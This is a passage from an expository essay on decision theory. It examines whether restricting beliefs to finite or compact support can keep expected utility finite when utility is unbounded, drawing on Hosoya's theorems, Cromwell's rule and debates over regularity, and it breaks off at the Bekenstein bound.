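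Coarse descriptions also hide an averaging step. "Rain" covers many possible amounts, and if the agent cares how much falls, the utility of "rain" has to be an average over those amounts. That average is itself an expected utility under a lottery with infinite support. In the St. Petersburg game, an agent could list the first thirty tosses separately and put everything else under "more than thirty tosses". The last of these 31 entries has no finite utility, because the expected prize remains infinite after thirty tails. Grouping outcomes is harmless only if the agent is indifferent between the members of each group, or if the averages within the groups are finite.

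### Learning from a finite list

A finite list of hypotheses also limits what an agent can learn from evidence. In Bayesian learning, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Any hypothesis left off the list starts with probability zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

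Suppose an agent considers three possible biases for a coin, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where the bias is the probability of heads, and assigns probability ⅓ to each. The true bias is 0.65, which is not on the list and lies halfway between 0.5 and 0.8.

The long-run result depends on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true bias q and a candidate bias p, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

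This is how much worse, on average per toss, predictions based on the candidate are than predictions based on the true bias, measured in log probability. It is zero if the candidate is correct and positive otherwise.

| Candidate bias | Divergence from a true bias of 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0.061 |

Belief settles on the candidate with the smallest divergence, which is 0.5. The odds of 0.5 against 0.8 grow on average by a factor of about e^0.015 per toss. After 100 tosses with 65 heads, they are between 4 and 5 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, they are about 4 million to 1, and 0.2 is far less probable than either.

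The agent is now practically certain that the coin is fair. Yet a fair coin would give about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the observed number is more than nine standard deviations too high. More tosses will not correct the mistake. If someone offers 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, the agent will sell one before every toss and lose 0.10 per ticket on average for as long as the offer lasts.

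A longer list mostly fixes this. With candidates at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, the agent's belief would settle on 0.65 itself, and if the true bias were 0.655, the agent would be off by only about 0.005. This works because a bias has to lie between 0 and 1, so a finite grid can come close to every possible value. It doesn't work for a quantity with no upper limit, because most of the range lies beyond the end of any finite grid.

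The example also shows that a finite list of hypotheses can still allow infinitely many outcomes. Under each of the three biases, the first head may come on any toss, so the agent's belief about the number of tosses has infinite support. Uncertainty about the bias can also make a finite expected utility infinite. The utility function 1.9ⁿ has a finite expectation for a fair coin, but if the bias may be 0.2, the chance of a long wait shrinks by only a fifth with each toss, and the expectation is infinite. An agent who wants finite support therefore has to limit the outcomes as well as the hypotheses, for example by being certain that nobody will toss the coin more than a thousand times.

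### Finite minds and finite computers

The best-known defence of finite support appeals to the mind's limits. In the 2022 forum debate, one commenter suggested that even if there may be infinitely many possible outcomes, a person can have beliefs about only finitely many at a time. A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* similarly suggested that any real choice comes from some finite computation, so it could perhaps always be understood as a choice between finite lotteries. The commenter was not sure what this meant, if anything.

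However, a finite mind can use a rule to hold a belief about infinitely many outcomes, because only the description of the belief has to be finite. The short sentence "The first head comes on toss n with probability 2⁻ⁿ" covers infinitely many outcomes, and a few lines of algebra show that the expected number of tosses is 2.

Christiano instead replied that he could not find a finite distribution that described his own beliefs. If he listed ways the universe might be, any stopping point would leave out universes he found plausible. The defender admitted that this made finite support less attractive. Someone could still appeal to physics, since there may be a limit to how much information a region of space can contain, but that is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

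Another defence appeals to computers. They store most numbers to a fixed precision, so a computer that estimates a distance already chooses from a finite set of values, and little goes wrong. If anything, this shows that finite lotteries make good approximations. How good they are depends on the utility function. Take a quantity x that is uniform between 0 and 1, and replace it with N equally likely values, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The table gives the expected utility for two utility functions:

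| Number of values N | Utility x² | Utility 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.385 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 14.39 |
| Original uniform distribution | ⅓ | Infinite |

The choice of grid hardly matters for x², because the error disappears as the grid gets finer, but it determines the answer for 1/x. Finite support guarantees a finite number in every row, but an agent who moves from a thousand values to a million nearly doubles the value of the gamble without learning anything about x.

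Utilities that jump also cause trouble. If the computer rounds every quantity to the nearest litre, the earlier agent who values only whole numbers of litres may have an enormous expected utility, even though the unrounded quantity almost certainly has utility 0. Rounding is therefore a good defence only if utility changes little between neighbouring values. An agent who relies on it has already given up the unrestricted utility that made finite support necessary.

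Computers can represent lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. A program can store a Gaussian as a mean and a variance, and it can calculate exactly with formulas where rounding would introduce error. For example, it can find where two lines cross from their equations, without searching a grid of points.

### The convex hull of the outcomes

A more mathematical defence of finite support is that it follows from a natural definition that does not assume it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest set that contains those points and every mixture of any two of its own members. For the three corners of a triangle, it is the whole triangle, including the interior. If the points are sure outcomes, the convex hull is the set of all simple lotteries, which are the lotteries with finite support, even if there are infinitely many outcomes.

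Simple lotteries are a natural place to begin because an agent who can face any outcome for certain, and can mix any two permitted lotteries, must permit every simple lottery. The agent may also permit others, because the lotteries under which a given utility function is integrable are also closed under such mixtures.

The axioms for larger sets are also fairly ordinary. As Spinu and Wakker present it, one of Fishburn's theorems adds two conditions to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It applies to sets of lotteries that are closed under finite mixtures and under learning that the result lies in some range of the preference order. The first condition is that a lottery certain to give something at least as good as y is at least as good as y. The second is that if a lottery is better than some simple lottery, there is an outcome x such that it is still at least as good as the simple one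 after the agent learns that its result will be no better than x. A lottery therefore can't be better solely because of prizes beyond every limit. Both conditions also apply with better and worse swapped. Together they ensure that the agent values every lottery in the set at a finite expected utility. Wakker later extended this approach in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models* (1993), with a condition called truncation-continuity that admits Gaussian distributions without requiring bounded utility.

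### Beliefs as sequences of finite lotteries

The same defender of finite support proposed in the forum debate that if an agent can keep thinking of new possibilities, its beliefs might be described by a sequence of longer and longer finite lotteries rather than a single one. The later lotteries in the sequence have to differ from each other by less and less. One measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two lotteries assign to the same event.

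The coin game provides an example. Let Lₙ be the lottery that stops the game after n tosses and gives the leftover probability of 2⁻ⁿ to an outcome with utility 0. Every later lottery in the sequence is within 2⁻ⁿ of Lₙ, so as beliefs the lotteries converge quickly. Their expected utilities need not:

| Utility if the first head comes on toss k | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | L₄ | L₅ | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
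| k | 0.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.78 | Approaches 2 |
| 2ᵏ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Grows without limit |
| 2ᵏ for odd k, −2ᵏ for even k | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never settles |
| (−4)ᵏ | −2 | 2 | −6 | 10 | −22 | Swings ever more widely |

In the last row, the agent's successive changes of mind involve smaller and smaller probabilities but larger and larger amounts of utility. Each lottery is simple and satisfies the restriction, but the sequence as a whole has no expected utility.

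An agent could accept that some sequences have no value and rank the others. It would then have to explain how to mix two sequences, and the defender conceded that this is unclear. The obvious method is to mix them term by term. The lotteries in the third row are worth 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and leaving out the first gives a sequence worth 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Neither sequence has a value, and both approach the same belief. But an equal mixture of the two is worth ½ at every step, while mixing the first sequence with itself gives 1, 0, 1, 0 again. Whether the mixture has a value therefore depends on how the agent numbered the lotteries.

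A preference can reverse in the limit even when a sequence of lotteries approaches a guaranteed outcome. Let x* be an outcome with utility 0 and x₀ one with utility 1. The nth lottery gives x* with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise gives an outcome whose utility is more than 2ⁿ. Every lottery in the sequence is better than x₀, but the sequence approaches getting x* for certain, which is worse than x₀. Hosoya uses lotteries of this kind to prove that utility must be bounded if preferences between simple lotteries are always preserved in such limits.

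Christiano pointed out that an agent could treat two sequences differently even if they approach the same belief. But then something in the agent's state of knowledge has to determine which of the many sequences represents its belief, and the agent needs sensible preferences over sequences. He did not find the idea compelling, and the defender came to regard the sequences as an ugly hack.

The defender also saw that, for the sequences to be well behaved, the probabilities of newly considered possibilities have to shrink fast enough to keep utility integrable. If the agent adds possibilities one by one without changing the probabilities of earlier ones, as in the coin game, the expected utilities then converge. But an agent who satisfies that condition can hold the infinite lottery directly instead of a sequence of finite ones.

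## Compact support with continuous utility

The compromise from the 2022 forum debate relaxes the requirement on beliefs from finite to compact support, but requires utility to be continuous. On the real line, this again allows uniform distributions and Gaussians truncated on both sides.

Compact support also avoids some of the problems that finite support causes for learning. The agent who considered only three possible biases for a coin became practically certain that it was fair after seeing 650 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the agent instead starts with belief spread evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, the same evidence centres that belief on 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.015.

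### Why a continuous function on a compact set is bounded

A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already cover it. The set of numbers greater than 0 and no greater than 1 is not compact. The open intervals from ½ to 2, from ⅓ to 2, from ¼ to 2 and so on cover it, but any finite selection of them misses some numbers near 0.

If we add 0 to the set, the cover needs another interval to contain it, say from −0.01 to 0.01. This interval also contains all the small numbers that caused the difficulty, and the interval from 1/101 to 2 covers the rest. However small the interval around 0 is, finitely many of the other intervals cover the remaining numbers.

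When distances are defined between outcomes, a set of outcomes is compact exactly when every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The real line is not compact because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no such subsequence.

Let K be a compact set of outcomes and u a continuous utility function. Then u is bounded on K:

1. Around each outcome x in K there is an open region where utility differs from u(x) by less than 1. This follows from continuity.
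2. These regions together cover K, so finitely many of them also cover it.
3. Every outcome in K therefore has a utility within 1 of one of finitely many numbers, and the largest and smallest of these numbers limit u on K.

Every continuous utility function is integrable under every belief with compact support. The outcome lies in the support with probability 1, and a continuous function is bounded on a compact set, so the expected absolute value of utility is finite. Utility can still be unbounded overall, because the bound can differ between lotteries. If utility equals x, it never exceeds 10 under a uniform distribution from 0 to 10, and never exceeds a million under one from 0 to a million.

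Neither compact support nor continuous utility alone guarantees a finite expectation. The earlier utility function 1/x has an infinite expectation under the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. If 0 is a possible outcome, the support is compact, but the utility function is discontinuous at 0 whatever finite value it takes there. If 0 is not a possible outcome, 1/x is continuous, but the support excludes 0 and so is not compact.

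This affects the logarithm of wealth, which is continuous for all positive amounts but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. An agent with this utility function needs beliefs that put a positive lower limit on wealth as well as an upper one. This rules out a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 million euros, even though its expected utility is finite, at about 12.8.

Beliefs with compact support are closed under finite mixtures, because the union of two compact sets is compact. Their support also stays compact after learning, which can remove outcomes but can't add any. Rounding outcomes to a fine enough grid gives expected utility to any desired accuracy. For example, if utility is eˣ and x lies between 0 and 10, a rounding error of r changes utility by at most about 22,000r. A higher limit on x requires a finer grid for the same accuracy. If x can be as high as 20, the factor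 is about 485 million.

### Hosoya's theorems

So far we have taken the utility function as given, but an agent's preferences must meet certain conditions for such a function to exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are not enough, because they do not determine the value of an infinite lottery, even one with compact support. A further condition must connect infinite lotteries to simple ones.

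The usual continuity condition is stated in terms of weak convergence. A sequence of lotteries converges weakly to P if the expectation of every *bounded* continuous function approaches its expectation under P. Preferences are continuous if, whenever Pₙ converges weakly to P, Qₙ converges weakly to Q, and each Pₙ is at least as good as the matching Qₙ, P is also at least as good as Q.

With unbounded utility, preferences can reverse in the limit, as in the earlier sequence of increasingly good but unlikely prizes. Ordinary continuity and independence together therefore imply that utility is bounded. Hosoya traces this difficulty to a 1972 theorem by Jean-Michel Grandmont, who sought conditions that would make utility continuous and obtained functions that were also always bounded.

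*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) reaches the same limit. It derives a bounded utility function from continuous preferences over all lotteries, and recovers unbounded ones by adding integrability conditions on the lotteries. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) shows that ordinary continuity rules out risk aversion over gains and losses of every size. An agent who always prefers the average of a gamble to the gamble itself has a concave utility function, one whose slope never increases. No such function on the whole real line is bounded unless it is constant. If utility rises by 1 between 0 and 1, for example, it must fall by at least 1 with every unit step to the left of 0.

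Hosoya replaces it with a weaker condition called sequential continuity. This condition requires a sequence of closed sets of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each in the interior of the next, that together contain every outcome. Preferences must be preserved in the limit only for sequences of lotteries whose prizes all lie in one of these sets. If outcomes are amounts of money, for example, Xₙ could contain every amount from −n to n. If the prizes in a sequence of lotteries grow without bound, no single Xₙ contains them all, so the condition doesn't apply to that sequence.

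Two theorems follow, both for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking:

- For simple lotteries, the ranking has a continuous expected utility function if and only if it satisfies independence and sequential continuity. The outcomes need only form a Hausdorff space, where any two outcomes have open regions around them that do not overlap.
- For lotteries with compact support, the same equivalence holds if the outcomes form a separable metric space. This means that they have distances between them, and that some countable set of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to all the others, as the fractions do on the real line.

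One direction of the proof starts with a continuous utility function u and defines Xₙ as the set of outcomes with utility between −n and n. Since u is bounded on each Xₙ, taking limits preserves preferences between distributions on that set. In the other direction, the ordinary theorem gives a bounded continuous utility function on each Xₙ. Once these functions share a zero and a unit, they agree wherever their domains overlap, so they combine into a single function whose bounds on Xₙ can grow with n. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses sequential continuity in much the same way.

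Compactness matters when the agent compares two infinite lotteries. The interiors of the sets Xₙ cover both supports, and since the supports are compact, finitely many of these interiors are enough. The sets grow with n, so the largest of these finitely many sets contains both supports. Within that set, simple lotteries can approximate every lottery arbitrarily closely, and preferences are preserved under limits. The agent's ranking of simple lotteries therefore determines its ranking of all lotteries with compact support.

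This argument does not extend to the Gaussian, whose support is the whole real line. If utility equals x, no Xₙ on which utility is bounded contains that support. Hosoya accepts the restriction to compact support as unavoidable for the problem, because without it an unbounded continuous function may have no expectation.

### Why allowing every continuous utility requires compact support

In a separable metric space, every belief without compact support gives an infinite expectation to some continuous utility function. The proof adapts the earlier construction for finite support, but has to avoid jumps:

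1. If the support is not compact, it contains a sequence of distinct outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with no convergent subsequence. Each xₙ is therefore some positive distance away from all the others.
2. Draw a ball around each xₙ, with a radius of at most 1/n and at most a third of that distance. No two balls overlap.
3. Let pₙ be the probability of the inner ball with half that radius. It is positive because xₙ belongs to the support.
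4. Let utility be 2/pₙ at xₙ, and let it fall in a straight line to 0 at the edge of the ball. Utility is 0 outside the balls.
5. Utility is at least 1/pₙ throughout each inner ball, so each ball contributes at least pₙ × 1/pₙ = 1 to expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

The function could be discontinuous only at a point where every neighbourhood meets infinitely many balls. Since the radii shrink to zero, a subsequence of their centres would converge to that point. Step 1 rules this out, so the function is continuous.

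For a standard Gaussian, bumps of radius ½ at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 need heights of about 17, 72, 830, 26,000 and 2.1 million. The heights rise this fast because the probabilities fall quickly, but a continuous function can have bumps of any height.

Separability ensures that a support exists. Hosoya notes that in some non-separable spaces, the set of outcomes whose every neighborhood has positive probability can itself have probability zero.

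A belief is therefore safe for every continuous utility function if and only if it has compact support. A rule that admits even one Gaussian must exclude some continuous utility functions. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) points out that in a standard investment problem in economics, the rate of return has unbounded support and utility is typically unbounded too. An agent who requires compact support has to change the usual model of returns, even if expected utility under that model is finite.

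### How the restriction depends on the topology

A topology specifies which sets of outcomes are open, and hence which outcomes count as close together. It determines which supports are compact and which utility functions are continuous, so an agent with fixed beliefs and utilities may satisfy the compromise under one topology and violate it under another.

In the discrete topology, every set is open, including each set that contains a single outcome. Finitely many of these single-outcome sets can't cover an infinite set, so only finite sets are compact. Every function is continuous because every set of outcomes is open. Requiring compact support and continuous utility therefore amounts to requiring finite support and allowing any utility function.

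The whole numbers on the real line have this topology. For a belief about the number of planets, people or coin tosses, compact support is therefore the same as finite support. This applies to Christiano's worry, which was about the number of happy people.

**Infinite sequences of coin tosses.** Suppose that each outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and that two sequences are close if they agree on many tosses from the start (the product topology). The set of all such sequences is compact. To prove this, suppose that some collection of open sets covers it but no finite number of them do. Then no finite number cover all the sequences that start with heads, or no finite number cover all those that start with tails. We can therefore choose a first toss for which finite covering fails, then a second toss in the same way, and so on. The resulting sequence lies in one of the open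 sets, and for some n that set also contains every sequence with the same first n tosses. This contradicts the choice of those n tosses, since a single open set covers all the sequences that start with them.

Every belief about the sequence now has compact support, so the compromise doesn't restrict beliefs. But every continuous utility function is bounded, so the number of heads before the first tail, which is unbounded, can't be continuous. It equals n for a sequence that starts with n heads and then a tail. As n grows, these sequences approach the sequence of all heads, and no finite value there would make the function continuous.

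For a fair coin, the expected number of heads before the first tail is only 1, but an agent cannot have this number as its utility if we require beliefs with compact support and continuous utility. If the outcome is the infinite sequence of tosses, the utility is not continuous. If the outcome is the number of heads, the utility is continuous, but the belief does not have compact support. Which condition fails depends on how the outcome is described, even though the coin and the agent's interest in it are the same.

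Continuity in the product topology also imposes a condition that many agents would reject. For any small amount of utility, there must be some toss after which all the remaining tosses together make less than that much difference. If each head stands for a happy year, the agent must care less and less about distant years. This excludes any agent who values every happy year equally, whatever that agent believes.

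**Infinite-dimensional spaces.** In ordinary three-dimensional space, a closed ball is compact. This fails when an outcome has infinitely many dimensions, such as a record of the temperature at every moment of a day. Suppose the distance between two temperature curves is their largest difference at any moment. The curves that stay between 0 and 30 degrees are those within 15 degrees of a constant 15, so they form a closed ball, but it is not compact.

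This ball is not compact. It contains smooth waves that swing between 10 and 20 degrees once a day, twice a day, three times a day and so on. Any two of them differ by at least 5 degrees at some moment, so the sequence has no convergent subsequence. An agent who is certain that the temperature will stay between 0 and 30 degrees still doesn't satisfy the compromise. A limit on the rate of change, such as 10 degrees per hour, would make the set compact, but the agent would also have to be certain of that limit.

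### Limits in the order of preference

Around 1970, the statistician Morris DeGroot and the economist John Ledyard used a restriction that needs no topology. A lottery satisfies it if, for some outcomes a and b, the result is certain to be at least as good as a and no better than b. Utility then lies between u(a) and u(b), so its expectation is finite even if u is discontinuous.

If utility is continuous, every lottery with compact support satisfies this older condition, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum and a minimum. But a lottery can satisfy the condition without having compact support. Suppose an agent collects rain in a tank and doesn't care about any rain after the tank is full. An exponential distribution over rainfall has no upper limit, so its support isn't compact, but every outcome is at least as good as an empty tank and no better than a full one.

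| Belief | Utility | Compact support? | Between two outcomes? | Finite expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/x, with 0 at x = 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential rainfall | Rain in the tank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian | x | No | No | Yes |

The older condition avoids arguments over topology, but it makes the permissibility of an agent's beliefs depend on what the agent wants. If the agent buys a tank with unlimited capacity and starts to value every extra litre, its forecast of the rain becomes impermissible. With compact support and a fixed topology, the same forecasts are permissible for everyone.

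The condition also excludes some beliefs that are safe for the agent's own utility function, even when that function is bounded. For example, the utility function x/(1 + |x|) stays strictly between −1 and 1. For any outcome b, a Gaussian gives positive probability to outcomes better than b, so the condition forbids it even though its expected utility is finite.

In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models*, Wakker credits DeGroot with pointing out that it would be desirable to extend the theory beyond bounded lotteries. Wakker says the obstacle was the lack of a condition on observable preferences that could separate unbounded lotteries with a finite expectation from those with an infinite or undefined one. The axioms in Fishburn's 1975 paper were an early way around this obstacle.

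### Is a compact set too small?

A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* thought compact support was almost as strict as finite support. They argued that in a space that isn't compact, the agent must assign probability 1 to a set that is infinitely small compared with the rest of the space.

The interval from −5 to 5 on the real line has length 10, and the rest of the line is infinitely long, but a standard Gaussian puts all but about 6 in 10 million of its probability in that interval. More generally, for any distribution on the real line and any positive probability, however small, some finite interval leaves out less than that probability. No distribution can spread belief evenly over the whole line, so the length of the excluded part is a poor measure of how much belief the agent has to give up.

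The objection is stronger in infinite-dimensional spaces, where a compact set contains no ball, however small. If an agent is certain that the temperature never changes by more than 10 degrees per hour, then for every temperature curve it considers possible, it also rules out an almost identical curve with a tiny but very rapid flicker. On the real line, by contrast, the permitted interval contains every outcome close to its midpoint.

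Even on the real line, an agent can lose a great deal of expected utility along with very little probability. The table compares a standard Gaussian with versions cut off at five and six standard deviations:

| Utility | Cut off at 5 | Cut off at 6 | Full Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.99999 | 1.00000 | 1 |
| e⁵ˣ | 134,000 | 226,000 | 268,000 |
| e raised to the power x² | 45,000 | 9.0 million | Infinite |

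For x², the cut-off barely changes expected utility, so there is little reason to require one. For e⁵ˣ, a cut-off at five standard deviations removes half the expected utility. In the last row, compact support makes an infinite expectation finite, but moving the cut-off from five to six multiplies that expectation by 200. The agent therefore needs a reason to be certain of one particular limit, and the Gaussian provides no such reason because it assigns positive probability beyond every limit.

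## What it takes to be certain of an upper limit

On a scale that never ends, finite support and compact support both require an agent to give probability zero to everything beyond some particular number. Being certain that the quantity is finite isn't enough, because an agent can be certain that a queue isn't infinitely long without being certain of any particular limit on its length.

### A limit that exists but that nobody knows

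A box holds N tickets, numbered from 1 to N, and someone draws one at random. The agent doesn't know N and gives each possible value probability 2⁻ᴺ, so N = 1 has probability ½, N = 2 has probability ¼, and so on. Let x be the number on the drawn ticket.

Every hypothesis about the box sets a limit on x. If there are 40 tickets, x can't exceed 40. The agent is therefore certain that there is a limit. But for any number you name, the agent gives some probability to a box with more tickets than that, and so to a higher draw. The probability that x exceeds 10 is about 1 in 6,500, and the probability that it exceeds a million is also positive. So the agent's overall belief about x has infinite, non-compact support.

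Whether this causes trouble depends on the utility function. With N tickets in the box, the average draw is (N + 1)/2. The average of N is 2, so the average of x is 1.5, and an agent whose utility equals x has nothing to worry about. If utility is 4ˣ, the sum looks like this:

| Number of tickets N | Probability | Expected utility given N | Contribution to overall expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
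| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 85 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 139,810 | 137 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | About 73 billion | About 70,000 |

The contributions keep growing, so expected utility is infinite. Even 2ˣ grows too fast for expected utility to be finite, because each N then contributes at least 1/N, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound.

The agent could satisfy both restrictions by becoming certain that the box holds at most a thousand tickets. But this places an upper limit on another upper limit, and the agent needs a reason to be certain of it too. If the agent is unsure whether the figure should be a thousand, ten thousand or something higher still, it still has no upper limit it is certain of.

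Now suppose that someone will count the tickets tomorrow and announce the total. Whatever the total is, the agent's belief about x will then have finite support. The restrictions therefore permit every belief the agent might hold tomorrow but forbid the one it holds today, although the only difference is that it knows less today.

### Cromwell's rule

In Bayesian learning, a probability of zero stays at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid, and in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) he proposed an extra axiom, which he called Cromwell's rule. If a quantity has finitely many possible values, none of them may have probability zero. If it is continuous, its probability density must be positive everywhere or, in another wording, no open set may have probability zero. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Church of Scotland to remember that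 it might be wrong. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese".

Lindley's example is a scientist who is certain that the digits in a long string of zeros and ones are independent, with a chance of ½ for each. After 100 zeros, the scientist still gives probability ½ to the next digit being a one. A colleague who spreads belief over every possible chance of a one will learn from the zeros. But after a string that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, this colleague will still predict a one with probability of about ½, because the model assumes that no digit depends on the previous digit. A model that allows such dependence can predict the alternating string but not 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each of these models gives zero density to patterns that the next model allows.

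In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, also published in 1980, the philosopher David Lewis required regularity of any reasonable starting belief. He wanted an agent to be able to learn any proposition that is true in some possible world, but the usual formula for the probability of A given B, P(A and B)/P(B), has no value when P(B) is zero. He also thought that an agent who violated regularity would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

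Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, added a betting argument the same year. An agent who gives probability zero to x being above 100 should regard £0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if x is above 100. Selling the ticket at that price risks losing £1 with no chance of a gain. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book" argument because the loss is possible rather than guaranteed.

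### The case against regularity

No belief about a continuous quantity can give every possible value a positive probability. At most one outcome can have a probability above ½, at most two above ⅓, and so on. We can therefore list all the outcomes with positive probability, but no list can include every point in an interval of the real line. Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, illustrates this with a dart that lands at random between 0 and 1, where each point has probability zero even though the dart has to land on one of them.

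Lewis answered by letting probabilities be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hájek describes an arms race in which infinitesimals give the dart's points positive probability, but an opponent can then describe a dart with even more places to land. He credits Alexander Pruss with a proof that the opponent always wins, because regularity fails whenever there are more outcomes than values for probability to take. Infinitesimals are also awkward because, as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows, the regular probability of a set of outcomes can change when the set moves without changing its shape.

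In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Kenny Easwaran (2014) answers the arguments for regularity. He replies to Skyrms that the sale has an expected value of exactly zero, so the agent may break the tie on other grounds, such as the fact that it can only lose by selling. He replies to Lewis's first argument that the usual formula needn't define conditional probability. Karl Popper's axioms treat conditional probability as basic, and under them an agent can learn something that had probability zero.

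The charge that assigning probability zero makes people stubborn can be answered whether or not they can learn propositions of probability zero. If they can, then under axioms like Popper's, learning one can raise the probability of others from zero, so nobody has to be stubborn. If they can't, perhaps because no one can observe a dart's position with infinite precision, then there is nothing wrong with never believing such propositions.

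Easwaran and Hájek also suggest ways to rank a possible event of probability zero above an impossible one. Thong (2023) gives a counterexample to both suggestions in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, so this part of the reply is less secure. The main point about the dart doesn't depend on that part.

### Why excluding a tail is worse than excluding a point

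These objections defeat the demand that every *point* should have positive probability. They give no reason to assign probability zero to everything above 100, which is one event rather than uncountably many. On the real line, the dart example also doesn't affect Lindley's wording, which is about open sets. A Gaussian satisfies that wording because it gives every interval a positive probability, while a belief with compact support violates it.

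An agent that excludes a single point also loses very little. If x is 150, an agent with a Gaussian belief gives exactly 150 probability zero, but enough evidence can make it almost certain that x lies between 149.9 and 150.1. If an agent excludes everything above 100, its estimate will be off by at least 50 however much evidence it sees.

Easwaran's dilemma helps with the dart but not here, because people can learn that a quantity is above 100, often with a ruler or a pair of scales. The agent therefore needs a belief about what x would be if it were above 100, which its main belief doesn't supply. It could keep one in reserve, such as a uniform distribution from 100 to 1,000, and another in case x turned out to be above 1,000. Each of these beliefs has compact support, and the axioms for basic conditional probability allow the arrangement. I think this is the best reply available to a defender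 of compact support, but it works only if the agent ever has occasion to use its reserve beliefs.

There is also a difference in what the agent will pay for. Hájek compares having no ticket with having a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½. Both have an expected utility of zero, although the ticket can only help. Easwaran's tie-breaker lets the agent take the ticket, and this may be enough, since so little depends on a single point. But if an engineer is certain that no flood will ever rise above five metres, the tie-breaker lets her accept a sixth metre of wall only as a gift. If it costs one cent, she must refuse it, however many people live behind the wall.

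She might answer that a higher flood isn't a possibility for her. Easwaran's version of regularity only forbids an agent from giving probability zero to something it hasn't ruled out, so an agent who is really certain of a limit complies with it. Hájek mentions a stricter version, on which the *evidence* has to rule the thing out. On that version, the engineer must also be entitled to her certainty. Records of past floods may show that six metres is very unlikely, but they don't show that it can't happen, and neither does a wish to keep expected utility finite.

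### Evidence from beyond the limit

Learning never enlarges the support of a belief. The probability of A given B is at most P(A)/P(B), so if A has probability zero, it stays at zero after the agent learns any B of positive probability. The same holds when the agent learns a reading from an instrument with continuous errors.

Suppose an agent's belief about x is uniform from 0 to 100. An instrument measures x with a Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 10, and it reads 150. A second agent has almost the same belief but spreads a probability of one in a million evenly over the values from 100 to 200. The table shows how the two agents respond as more readings come in:

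| Readings | First agent's estimate of x | Second agent's probability that x is above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | One in a million |
| One reading of 150 | 98.1 | 78% |
| Two readings that average 150 | 99.0 | More than 99.9999% |
| A hundred readings that average 150 | 99.98 | Practically 100% |

The first agent treats each reading as a measurement of something just under 100, with a large error. After a hundred readings, its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so it has become extremely confident of a wrong answer. It behaves like the earlier agent that considered only three biases, except that its error comes from the edge of an interval rather than from gaps in a list.

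The reserve beliefs don't help, because the agent never uses them. Even if x is 100, the instrument has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of reading 150 or more, so the reading is surprising to the first agent but not impossible, and the ordinary rule for learning still applies. The agent would turn to its reserve beliefs only if it learned for certain that x was above 100, but real instruments and witnesses can nearly always be mistaken.

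A sensible person would at some point decide that the limit was wrong. Lindley similarly lets a scientist work with a simple model as long as its probability is only *near* one and the scientist is ready to abandon it when the data look strange. But an agent that learns by Bayes's rule and would abandon the limit after two odd readings wasn't certain of it to begin with. It gave some probability to values beyond 100, which the restriction forbids.

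Lindley also shows why the simple model is usually harmless. If an assumption has probability ε of being false, treating it as true changes the probability of any event by less than 2ε. When the doubt about the limit is one in a million, the error is negligible for a forecaster.

Expected utility has no such guarantee. It changes by ε times the difference between its value if the assumption is false and its value if the assumption is true, and that difference can be arbitrarily large when utility is unbounded. Before any readings, the expected value of 2ˣ is about 2 × 10²⁸ for the first agent in the table and 2 × 10⁵² for the second. The two agents would make the same forecasts but might make entirely different decisions, so an agent with this utility function can't defend a hard limit as a harmless simplification.

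### The defence from physics

Physics might supply the certainty that everyday evidence doesn't. One commenter in the 2022 forum debate suggested there may be only finitely many possible outcomes. The commenter proposed multiplying the maximum possible density of information by the volume of space and time we can affect before the universe runs down.

The first number comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. In 1981, in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, he argued that a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most

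S = 2πkRE/(ħc),

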